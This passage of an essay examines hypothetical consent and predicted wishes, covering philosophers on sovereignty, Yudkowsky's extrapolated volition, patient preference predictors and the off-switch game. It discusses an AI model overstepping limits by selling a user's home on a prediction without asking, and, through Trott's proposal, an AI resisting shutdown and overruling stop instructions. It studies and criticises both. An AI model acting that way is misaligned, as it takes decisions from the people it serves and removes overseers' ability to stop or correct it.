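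On this account, hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions bring out the desires a person identifies with and filter out those she would disown. A critic could reply that only the person's deep commitments matter, and that her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch tests this with a devout Christian Scientist who, had he been awake, would have lost his nerve and begged for the blood. His commitments imply a refusal, but the correct prediction is that he would have said yes. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do, and suggests that the commitment and the predicted answer may both count. Few people have clear intuitions about this case, so it gives hypothetical consent only modest support. But it does show a risk in relying on accurate predictions of answers. If Ana would say yes mainly because she finds it hard to refuse a direct request, the assistant could correctly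 predict her answer and still misjudge what she stands by.

### Having the final say

Enoch argues that autonomy includes two different things, non-alienation and sovereignty. Non-alienation means that one's life fits one's own deep commitments, and the Christian Scientist loses it if the doctor gives her blood. Sovereignty means having the final say over one's own affairs. In Enoch's example, his daughter is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt at dinner, even after he insists. He has no deep commitments about salt, but what he puts on his food is up to him, and she is overruling him.

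Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent is enough depends on why actual consent would matter in the given case. If it matters because people should live by their own commitments, a good prediction can sometimes serve the same purpose, but if it matters because the decision is theirs, a prediction can't, since it doesn't give them the final say. He argues that this is why no claim about what someone would have agreed to can make sex permissible after they have refused. He sees politics as similar, since a dictator would still deny people the final say even if his rule suited everyone's deepest commitments.

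The unconscious patient can't make a decision tonight, so the doctor who acts on a prediction takes no decision away from her. Ana can decide, and the assistant can reach her in a minute. If it sells her home without asking, it takes that decision away from her, even if she ends up with exactly the life she wants. A perfectly accurate prediction would remove only the risk of giving her the wrong life.

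Enoch leaves open the possibility that sovereignty matters only because people who run their own affairs usually end up with lives that fit them. If so, a perfect predictor would leave little reason to ask. But many people are deeply committed to making certain decisions themselves. Enoch says this about sex, and it is plausible about selling a home. A model that understood Ana well would predict that she wants to be asked, which would be a reason against acting on its other predictions about the flat.

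Enoch also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, Ana could be furious if the assistant acts without asking, even if it correctly predicted that she would say yes.

### What asking does between people

The argument so far has treated consent as a form of control. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, thinks this view is incomplete. He calls it the Gate Opener Model because it treats consent as a way of deciding who may come in.

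In Healey's main case, Mary can stop her husband, Ted, from touching her by raising a protective barrier at will. She also has the moral power to determine whether he may touch her, so she has all the control that the Gate Opener Model requires. But Ted doesn't recognise that he needs her consent, and he holds back only when the barrier stops him. Something is badly wrong between them, and Healey argues that the model can't account for the problem.

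On his Relational Model, consent also makes possible a valuable kind of relationship, in which Ted treats Mary's consent as a limit on what he may do and both of them know that he does. The same applies to smaller things, such as a book that Dan's mother gave him and his friend Carla wants to borrow. A locked door would give Dan control over the book, but when Carla asks, they both also know that she takes his say over it seriously.

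An AI could put someone in a situation like Mary's. Suppose the assistant tries to sell Ana's flat whenever it predicts that she would agree, and she has a button that always stops it in time. She would never lose her home against her will, but the assistant would hold back only when she stopped it. Many people would still object to that.

It is less clear that Healey's own explanation covers this case. He makes his claim mainly about friends and sexual partners, and thinks it probably extends to other dealings between people, such as a patient and a surgeon she has just met. He accepts that it may not suit arm's-length business dealings. The assistant may be incapable of respecting Ana, and its provider is a company she has never met. The argument applies much better to Ana's daughter. If her daughter used the assistant's prediction to sell the flat as a surprise, Ana could reasonably feel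 hurt that her daughter hadn't asked, however pleased she was with the result.

Healey also suggests that both parties must be able to observe an act of consent, and that each must know the other can observe it. He compares such an act to a traffic light that two people can both see. A prediction inside the assistant doesn't meet this condition, because Ana can't see it. She may not even know that the assistant is treating a question about her home as settled.

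Asking also changes who is responsible for mistakes. According to Healey, Bolinger's argument about moral risk relies on this. A surgeon can't see whether a patient really wants an operation, but a patient who consents takes on the risk of a mistake. If Ana says yes and regrets it, the mistake is normally hers, but if the assistant acts on a prediction and she is the one in a hundred who would have said no, the provider has wronged her.

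### Consent that someone could give

Some philosophers ask what a person could agree to, rather than what she would. They draw on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Kant illustrated it with someone who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* (Kahn 2022) discusses rival accounts of consent's role in this principle.

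Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard interpret it as a test of possible consent. The lender can't agree to the false promise, because if she knew it was false, she would no longer be deceived. By this test, the assistant may not sell Ana's flat behind her back, since she can't agree to a sale that depends on keeping her from knowing about it.

An open sale might pass the test and still be wrong. Pauline Kleingeld gives the example of killing a healthy man to give his organs to five others. She argues that because an extraordinary altruist could agree to this, the test fails to condemn it even when the man doesn't agree. She instead requires actual consent from a competent person who knows how others plan to use him. Kahn replies that Korsgaard judges an act partly by the principle behind it, and a surgeon willing to take organs by force is acting on a principle his victim can't consent to.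 On this reading the test does condemn the killing, but only because it considers whether the surgeon would respect a refusal.

Derek Parfit asks whether people could rationally consent to how others treat them. This test can rule out many acts, such as selling Ana's flat for a tenth of its value to please the provider. But she could just as rationally turn down a fair offer as accept it. If passing the test were enough for permission, the assistant could choose for her whenever there was more than one reasonable answer. Kahn raises a similar objection to Parfit's reading of Kant. Kant says that an act that fails the consent test fails to treat someone as an end, but he does not say that every act that passes treats them as one.

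Tests of rational consent are also more vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument. Enoch points out that asking what someone would accept if she were rational may already be asking about the reasons for accepting it. If the assistant says that a rational Ana would sell, it is mostly saying that she has good reasons to sell. She may agree that she does and still want to stay.

### Building an AI on a hypothetical will

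Some AI researchers have proposed giving a very powerful AI the goal of doing what people would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have box B.

Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what he would want if he were different in specified ways. Yudkowsky uses these:

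- *He knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *He thought faster.* With an extra week to think, he sees a much simpler way to get what he is after.
- *He were more the person he wished he were.* Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without the hatred, the wish would horrify him.
- *He had grown up farther together with other people.* People develop their views in company, so the AI has to model how they would influence one another.

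Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do this for all of humanity and act where the results agree. For one person, idealisation has the advantage of correcting false beliefs. If Ana wants to sell only because she wrongly thinks her daughter hopes she will, a prediction of her answer today will reflect that mistake, whereas an idealised Ana would know the truth.

But the idealised Ana may stop resembling the real one. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance. At a short distance, a person would readily agree with her extrapolated volition once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He warns that people who want to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people predict badly and like to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they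 should accept that. But he does not think the same precautions automatically suit a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should need much stronger evidence for a predicted "do this" than for a predicted "don't". In his example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He also proposed that the AI should call a programmer or shut down if the predictions become too chaotic. He revised his views before finishing the essay, and added that his rules for weighing predicted wishes might not belong in the AI's starting program.

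Under the proposal, if humanity's extrapolated volition were against acting on extrapolated volitions, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down. This protects against some mistakes, but it doesn't give anyone the final say, because the AI would be predicting the objection too.

Trott, in the online post *Alignment*, makes a simpler proposal for one person or a small group. He would tell a superhuman language model to take the person as she was before it became superhuman, and do what she, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". Trott thinks alignment is hard because people try to control something that can manipulate them. The AI could change what she wants now, but not what her earlier self would have wanted.

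That is a good reason to use a past self, but it gives the present self less control. Trott says "Maybe" such an AI would resist being turned off, depending on whether it thinks the earlier person would have wanted it to. The AI would treat an instruction to stop only as evidence of what that person would have wanted, and could overrule it. Commenters on the post also point out that writing down a goal does not make a machine pursue it. One argues that a language model trained only to predict text would continue the instruction with whatever usually follows such words, which may be fiction.

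### When the answer depends on the route

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal: it would be very difficult to build, and human values may not converge. Even one person's values might not settle on a single answer. A commenter on Trott's post collects years of similar objections. Someone's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she trusts it, which can affect how she judges the next one. Different experiences can leave her with different values. And, as Richard Ngo puts it, "there is no canonical way" to scale a human up, so designers must choose which of her abilities to improve.

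Suppose the assistant simulates Ana spending a month deciding whether to sell the flat. In some runs she spends the first week with her grandchild and then hears that her neighbour is ill. In others she hears about the neighbour first, promises to look after her, and visits the grandchild with that promise in mind. Of 1,000 runs, 600 end with Ana agreeing to sell and 400 with her staying. The runs differ only in what happens to Ana after they begin, so more data about her might not change these numbers, and whoever chooses the order of events can choose whether the simulated Ana agrees.

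The assistant could ask the idealised Ana which order she considers fairest, but it would have to idealise her first, and that might affect her reply. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty. Programmers have to choose a starting definition of volition, and he says that reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones or all lead to nearly the same one.

One commenter replies to the critics that an AI doesn't need to find the single best answer, because there are many futures people would love and picking one of them at random would be excellent compared with life today. Another suggests stopping the process early, because a person twice as intelligent, with ten times as long to think and ten times the information, might reach fairly stable conclusions even if extending the process without limit would give no stable answer. A third points out that people have to decide how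 to reflect on their values anyway, and that some ways are clearly better than others. The critic who collected the objections still expects the results to be almost arbitrary. Nobody has run the process, so it is hard to know who is right.

The reply is persuasive about how well people's lives would go, but much less so about whether the assistant has their permission to act. If Ana would be happy in either city, an assistant that brought about either life would have done her some good. But if some fair ways of thinking it through lead her to sell and others lead her to stay, the assistant can't claim that she would have agreed. And when several good lives are open to someone, it matters more that she makes the choice herself. A father who could prove that his son would be equally happy as a nurse or a carpenter would not be entitled to choose for him.

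### When a prediction is enough

Enoch adapts a case from John Stuart Mill in which a woman is about to step onto a bridge that she doesn't know is unsafe. You share no language, and the interpreter is several minutes away. You may hold her back, even though she is struggling, because she would stop if she knew about the bridge. If she still wants to cross after the interpreter has explained the danger, that prediction no longer justifies holding her back, and you need some other reason to stop her.

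A prediction can therefore justify acting for someone when she can't answer in time, waiting would seriously harm her, and the act fits her actual commitments. If she has already refused, her refusal must rest on a mistake that there is no time to correct. The act should also leave as much as possible for her to decide later. If a pipe bursts in Ana's flat while she is under anaesthetic, the assistant may call a plumber and pay with her money. If a buyer's offer for the flat expires during the operation, the assistant may ask for another day but shouldn't accept, because she can look for another buyer more easily than she can undo a sale.

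Predictions can also be enough for very minor acts. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch the example of gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop. Reordering coffee is similar, at least if Ana can easily cancel the order and hasn't asked the assistant to leave her shopping alone.

When a decision is important, belongs to Ana and can wait for her answer, even a perfectly accurate prediction is no substitute for asking her. Nor can a prediction override her informed refusal. But whether she would have agreed may still affect how serious the wrong is. Enoch makes this point using boxing. Someone who thinks the sport is wrong can still accept that punching a willing opponent is less bad than punching a stranger. Similarly, if the assistant sells the flat and Ana would have agreed, it has probably wronged her less than if she had wanted to stay, though the provider still owes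 her an apology.

In all these cases Ana will soon be able to speak for herself. When a patient may never be able to decide again, someone else has to choose, and a prediction of what the patient would have wanted may be the closest anyone can come to her own answer.

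## How well do predicted wishes serve patients who cannot decide?

Suppose Ana has a severe stroke. She cannot answer questions, even through a scanner, and her doctors do not expect her to make her own decisions again. A feeding tube would keep her alive. Without one she would die within weeks, and the doctors would keep her comfortable. She left no instructions, so the doctors turn to her daughter.

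In many countries, the daughter is supposed to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as Ana would have decided. She should set aside what she would want in Ana's place, and even what she thinks would be best for Ana. One influential textbook tells surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, to imagine the patient miraculously waking for a few moments and ask what the patient would choose.

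Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, explain when substituted judgment applies. Doctors and surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating how she wants to be treated if she can no longer decide. If she expressed none, they should use substituted judgment. If nobody knows anything about her values, they should act in her best interests. Studies suggest that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when important decisions come up. Many of them have no directive, and the directives that do exist are often too vague to settle the question.

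### How often surrogates are wrong

Researchers test surrogates by asking someone who still has capacity which treatments she would accept in hypothetical medical situations, then asking her surrogate to predict her answers. Funer and Hempeler report that a 2006 systematic review of these studies by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 54 to 68 per cent correct, where random guessing would get 50 per cent.

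*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance. That fits the bottom of the range but understates the top, where a surrogate gets 68 answers in 100 right and a coin gets 50. But a coin may be too easy a comparison. If 70 people in 100 would refuse a feeding tube in Ana's condition, a stranger who knows only what most people want can predict refusal every time and be right 70 times in 100, slightly more often than a daughter who is right 68 times.

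Attempts to improve on surrogates' predictions have not helped much. Howard and colleagues cite studies in which discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make surrogates' predictions more accurate. Exercises to clarify the patient's values did not improve accuracy either, and doctors predict even less accurately than relatives do. Making decisions for patients can also harm surrogates. In one study, a third of relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions.

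All these accuracy figures depend on what people say about imagined illnesses. Ana might have answered one way at her kitchen table and another way after living with a stroke. Some people have no settled answer for a surrogate to predict.

### Predicting from people like her

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor (PPP). They would start by asking a large sample of the general public for their age, gender, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, the hospital would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

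The simplest model would find respondents who match Ana's age, gender and religion. If 280 of 400 such respondents said they would refuse a feeding tube after such a stroke, the model would give a 70 per cent chance that she would refuse. Hardly anyone in the survey would match her on every characteristic, so a fuller model would estimate how much each one matters.

Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the result. Doctors and surrogates could simply discuss it. They could treat it as a weak default and follow it unless the surrogate objects. Or they could treat it as a strong default and follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

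Many critics objected more to the basis of the prediction than to its likely accuracy. If Ana had spent years telling friends she would want every possible treatment, a PPP that used only her demographic details would still give 70 per cent. These critics argued that respecting her means deciding for reasons she would accept, and she might not accept a decision based on her postcode.

### Predicting from her own words

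Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, partly to answer this criticism. Developers would take an ordinary language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, in this case ones that Ana wrote or that describe her. This would make the model more likely to produce the kind of thing she would have written. Her daughter or her doctor could then ask it whether Ana would want the tube.

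The training texts could include Ana's emails, social media posts and medical records. If she had planned ahead, they could also include her answers to questionnaires about treatment, or her choices in a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that trade one benefit against another. After she lost capacity, her relatives could add their own answers about what she would want. Developers could also combine the P4 with the PPP by starting from a model already trained on population surveys.

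Earp and colleagues suggest giving more relevant texts more influence by training the model on them for more epochs, or complete passes through the data. The model might go through Ana's medical records ten times and her shopping history once. They want it to predict which treatment she would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences are. For example, she might care more about sparing her daughter the decision than about which treatment she gets.

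Proponents hope that a P4 could predict an unusual person's wishes better than a PPP could. It might also handle situations that no survey had covered, by finding general patterns in a person's choices.

### What the tests have found

According to Howard and colleagues, an early PPP predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as surrogates did, even though it left out age and other factors that correlate with those preferences.

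Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first predictor to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They tried several techniques on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing and retirement. The average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, which they describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. Those estimates come from other studies, so the result does not show that the model would have been more accurate than the participants' own relatives.

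Two projects have tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers gave it some of a person's answers in a discrete choice experiment and asked it to predict the rest. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time in one experiment and 69.9 per cent in another. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, and more answers made little difference. Few patients will have answered ten questions so similar to the one their doctors face. A 2026 poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes a similar test on choices between donor kidneys. It used synthetic choices generated from a statistical model of 605 real patients, so even a high score would only show that GPT-4 could recover patterns in that model.

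None of these systems was the fine-tuned model that Earp and colleagues had in mind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they say that they are working on a prototype but have not completed or formally tested one. They are encouraged by a study in which AI agents, each based on a two-hour interview with one of 1,052 people, predicted that person's answers to a social survey. They report that the agents were about 85 per cent accurate, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. But that figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, the agents would have been right 68 per cent of the time, which is the top of the range for surrogates. The survey questions were also not about medical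 treatment.

No published evidence seems to show that any predictor has improved a real decision about a patient who had lost capacity. Such evidence would be hard to get because the patient can't be asked whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could record these patients' preferences shortly before they lose capacity, compare them with predictions based on earlier data, and ask the patients again if they recover.

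### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better engineering would not fix the P4. Its supporters want its answers to be accurate and based on evidence about the individual patient. She thinks the P4 can meet both requirements only if the patient's texts already reveal the patient's preference, and in that case the family should read the texts.

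Her example is a woman who is unconscious after a car crash and might survive on life support, but would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and kept alive by a machine. A P4 fine-tuned on this message might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but fine-tuning removes most of the message's context. Her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent, that she wrote it to someone she trusted and that she was serious.

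If the patient never wrote about anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer from patterns in the original language model, such as a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. A PPP also relies on correlations, but openly. Marchegiani worries that a family will trust a P4 more because it was trained on the patient's own words and may write like her, even when nothing she wrote supports the answer. No current method can reliably trace such an answer to particular texts.

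She thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Perhaps the woman belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and often said she agreed. More recently she confided doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. The model will tend to reproduce the view that appears most often. Training it for extra epochs on important sources would not help, since both views appear in private conversations with people close to her.

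Marchegiani instead proposes what she calls a Patient Preference Retriever, an AI that would search the patient's texts and show the patient's family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family would have to weigh the evidence themselves, which she regards as a strength. The tool could also expose secrets, including other people's.

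Her proposal still involves some prediction, because the system sorts passages into evidence for and against life support. In her example, it lists the woman's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not have wanted life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she might have. Both are guesses, and the first is a poor one, because people who want every chance of survival also register as donors. But the family can at least see the passages and disagree with how the system sorted them.

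The dilemma also leaves out evidence that emerges only from many texts taken together. Ana may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but over thirty years she may have turned down painkillers that made her drowsy, left a hospital early against advice and complained whenever someone did up her coat for her. Together these suggest that she would hate to depend on others for everything, though none would settle the matter alone. A good surrogate reasons like this. A model that could do so reliably would be neither unnecessary nor unhelpful, but nobody has shown that a P4 can. Marchegiani's point about transparency is stronger, because a family that cannot see the evidence cannot tell a careful inference from a guess based on irrelevant data, such as takeaway orders.

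### The supporters' defence

Earp and colleagues published their 2026 defence a month before Marchegiani's article, so they were answering earlier critics, some of whom had raised similar points. Starke and Ralf Jox had warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and they say only experiments will show what works. They also find it ironic that Starke and Jox later built a promising predictor themselves.

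They mainly argue that critics demand more of a P4 than of the people who decide now. Surrogates also rely on old memories, are swayed by how a question is phrased, and often can't explain why the patient wanted something. Some patients have no surrogate at all. For them, a tool only as accurate as an average relative would be an improvement, and for other families it might make the decision feel less lonely. A P4 could also give reasons. In one example, the model cites an email in which John wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

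That example partly supports Marchegiani. A language model can invent an email, so John's family would have to find the original before relying on it, and once they had, they would no longer need the model's prediction. But the model's output would have shown them what to look for. A tool that retrieved the evidence and then based its estimate on it would answer much of her objection, though it would differ somewhat from the P4 she criticises.

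Earp and colleagues do not want a P4 to reproduce a choice that someone would make out of panic or weakness of will. Like Enoch, they would set aside a refusal that came only from a fear of needles. This makes the tests above harder to interpret, because they measured how often a system matched people's answers, and a P4 that correctly disregarded such a fear would be counted as wrong.

### Choosing before capacity is lost

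Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they think developers should put at least as much effort into helping people leave some. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a preference that the patient actually formed. Following Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they also argue that signing a directive is a decision, and not only evidence of what the patient wants. If Ana had written "no feeding tube", doctors who withheld one would be carrying out her choice.

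Digital tools could make this easier. Some existing apps describe possible futures and ask users what quality of life they would accept. Others store directives where a hospital can find them, or prompt doctors to raise the subject. A language model could explain resuscitation in simpler words or point out that two of Ana's instructions conflict. A P4 could predict her answers and draft them for her to correct while she is still well. The answers she approved would become her own instructions.

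Earp and colleagues like this last idea but doubt that directives can solve the problem. They point to decades of campaigns with disappointing results, and to a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that planning ahead influences treatment decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler reply that these failures call for better tools. A review they cite found that web-based programmes improved people's knowledge and increased documentation, but more documentation doesn't necessarily mean that people get the care they wanted. Funer and Hempeler also warn that an AI system could steer people towards particular answers or give them false information. Neither side has yet shown that its technology changes what happens to patients.

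### What patients, surrogates and doctors think

Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a patient preference predictor to help with decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated. According to Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 78.9 per cent said yes and 15.2 per cent said no.

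Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one said they would support using a PPP if it made surrogates more accurate, ten strongly and eleven moderately. One woman who had made decisions for her husband liked the idea of having a "road map" instead of a blank sheet of paper. According to the study's abstract, all five opponents based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the results section gives that reason for only two. Another opponent feared that algorithms would discriminate. The sample was small, and doctors had picked the participants.

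Nearly all of these surrogates thought that they, not the patient, should decide whether to use a PPP. Earlier studies suggest that most patients disagree, since they care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. Some surrogates said they did not need a PPP because they already knew what the patient wanted. They may have been wrong, but feeling sure makes the role easier to bear, and an accurate prediction could take that comfort away.

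German doctors were warier. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine about an imagined predictor that used medical records. The doctors were sceptical but did not reject it, and they thought more highly of human ethics advisers. Asked about benefits, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 objectivity. However, 146 feared that it would dehumanise decisions, 55 that doctors would rely on it too much and 46 that it would be wrong. One doctor worried that it would discriminate against disabled people, because many healthy people cannot imagine living with disabilities that the people who have them find quite tolerable. This is a serious problem for any predictor trained on healthy people's answers, and Ana's daughter could misjudge life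 with a disability in the same way.

### Evidence for a surrogate, or authority to treat?

As with the flat, a prediction is evidence of what the patient wants, but it does not give the doctors authority to insert or withhold the tube. That authority must come from something else, such as a directive, the law or the daughter's role as surrogate.

This matters less for Ana now than it did when she could answer questions. She can no longer exercise what Enoch calls sovereignty, but an accurate prediction would still help make her treatment fit her commitments. That is a good reason to let her daughter see a prediction, but a weaker reason to make it binding. If doctors treated a predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time as a strong default and nobody corrected it, three patients in ten would get the wrong treatment. Some philosophers have argued that AI should replace relatives if it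 proves more accurate and less biased, but Earp and colleagues want people to remain responsible for the decision, with the P4 as one source of information.

Whether it would make a difference if Ana had agreed to this in advance depends on what she agreed to. If she had signed a form letting the hospital train a model on her messages and show its predictions to her daughter, that would answer the objection about her own privacy, but not the one about the privacy of the friends who wrote to her. It also would not authorise any treatment. If she had instead written, "If I can't decide, do what the model predicts," she would have chosen how decisions should be made for her, much as if she had named a person to make them. Her doctors' authority to follow the prediction would then come from her instruction, however accurate the model was.

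An instruction like that would have to meet the usual conditions for valid consent. Ana would have to know roughly how often the model is wrong and which decisions it would cover. She would also be trusting an answer that nobody had seen yet. She could reduce that risk by asking the model about strokes, dementia and comas while she was well, and correcting its mistakes.

Earp and colleagues would ask people beforehand whether they want a P4, which data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. For patients whom nobody asked, they list four options without choosing one: relying on a surrogate's consent, using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not using a P4.

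### Why children are a harder case

Substituted judgment is based on the person the patient was when she could decide, but a young child has never been able to decide. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, ask whether a predictor could instead estimate what the child will want as an adult.

They begin with Hannah, a 12-year-old whose treatment for leukaemia had damaged her heart. Doctors recommended a transplant and expected her to die within months without one. She refused, understanding what that meant, and said she would not change her mind. The case is based on a real girl, Hannah Jones, who later accepted a transplant and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind. If a model had predicted this when she was 12, could her doctors have operated against her will?

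If Hannah had the capacity to decide, the usual view of adult patients suggests that the prediction could not justify overriding her refusal. An adult may refuse treatment even if everyone knows that she will regret it. This view is not settled for adolescents, because courts have sometimes overruled those who seemed to have capacity. It would be less controversial to tell Hannah about the prediction and let her think again.

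Wilkinson and colleagues think the case for prediction is strongest for children who lack full capacity now but will probably gain it. They see little case for it in children who never will, because those children will never become autonomous adults whose preferences could confirm the prediction. They conclude that even in the first group, a prediction can only help to show what is in the child's best interests, and cannot support substituted judgment in the adult sense.

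One reason is that the adult's later opinion doesn't show what she would have chosen as a child. A woman of 30 may be glad that doctors operated on her at 12 only because living with the result changed her. Researchers would also have to wait years to check each prediction. And the data would come only from survivors, since a child who refuses life-saving treatment and dies can never judge that refusal as an adult.

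The decision can also shape the preference being predicted. Sometimes a young person builds an identity around what she chose and later endorses it, so two opposite decisions could each match "what she would have wanted". Other choices lead to regret whichever option is chosen. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that Hannah may have changed her mind partly because her doctors let her refuse. If the doctors had used a correct prediction of her later consent to justify forcing the operation on her, she might never have come to agree with it.

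## Does an AI that learns preferences have a reason to ask permission?

After a stroke left Ana unable to answer, her daughter had to guess what she wanted, but when Ana is well, her assistant can ask her whether to sell the flat. Whether it asks depends on the goal its designers gave it. If its only goal is to give Ana what she wants, it has a good reason to ask when it is unsure, but that reason weakens as its predictions improve.

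### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what someone wants, but it does not settle what a machine should do with the estimate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The robot should help her get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. They also point out that the robot would learn more if she showed it where she keeps the spare supplies, or if it asked what a button is for, than if it only watched her make coffee as efficiently as possible.

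Researchers model preference learning as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. The human knows her own reward function and the robot does not, but both score points according to it. Both know at the start how likely each possible reward function is. Each then sees what the other does, and the robot uses the human's actions to update its estimate of her reward function. Since the robot scores only when the human gets what she wants, it has a reason to learn what that is, and she has a reason to teach it.

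In one of their examples, a human can make two office supplies, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own production, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would know that she prefers paperclips but not by how much, so it might make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that knows she is teaching it can infer that she values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. The items she makes are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips would be, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

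The assistant's inference from Ana's answer depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If Ana says yes to every question, the assistant learns nothing about the flat from her yes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when a machine would let someone stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

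Suppose the human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Then a robot that waits gets every benefit it would get by acting, and avoids every harm. Waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

This works only if the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could learn nothing from her decision and would gain nothing by waiting for it.

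### When Ana's assistant would ask

For Ana's assistant, proposing a sale and waiting amounts to asking permission. Suppose that selling is worth +10 if she wants it and −100 if she doesn't, and that leaving the flat alone is worth 0. Asking costs 0.5, for the interruption. Suppose also that her answer always matches what she wants. If p is the probability that she wants to sell, the assistant expects:

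- selling without asking: 10p − 100(1 − p)
- asking, and selling only if she says yes: 10p − 0.5

Asking is better than selling unasked when 100(1 − p) is more than 0.5, which means when p is below 0.995.

| Probability that Ana wants to sell | Sell unasked | Ask first | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −96.7 | −0.2 | Leaves the flat alone |
| 50% | −45 | 4.5 | Asks |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.0 | Asks |
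| 99.9% | 9.89 | 9.49 | Sells unasked |

At 95 per cent confidence, the assistant asks, as most people would hope. At 99.9 per cent, it sells her home without asking, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 0.1, while asking loses 0.5. Larger stakes raise the threshold but do not remove it. If an unwanted sale were worth −1,000, the assistant would stop asking at 99.95 per cent.

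Research on AI agents built from language models uses similar rules. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that ask a question only when the most they can expect to learn from it outweighs the burden of the interaction. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the decision, even if the agent is less sure about something else. Ana's assistant might have no idea what colour she would paint a new kitchen, but it should ask whether she wants to sell. Timing also matters, because an irreversible step can rule out later options. If the assistant becomes unsure only after it has signed the contract, it is too late for a question to help her.

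### What if her answer might be wrong?

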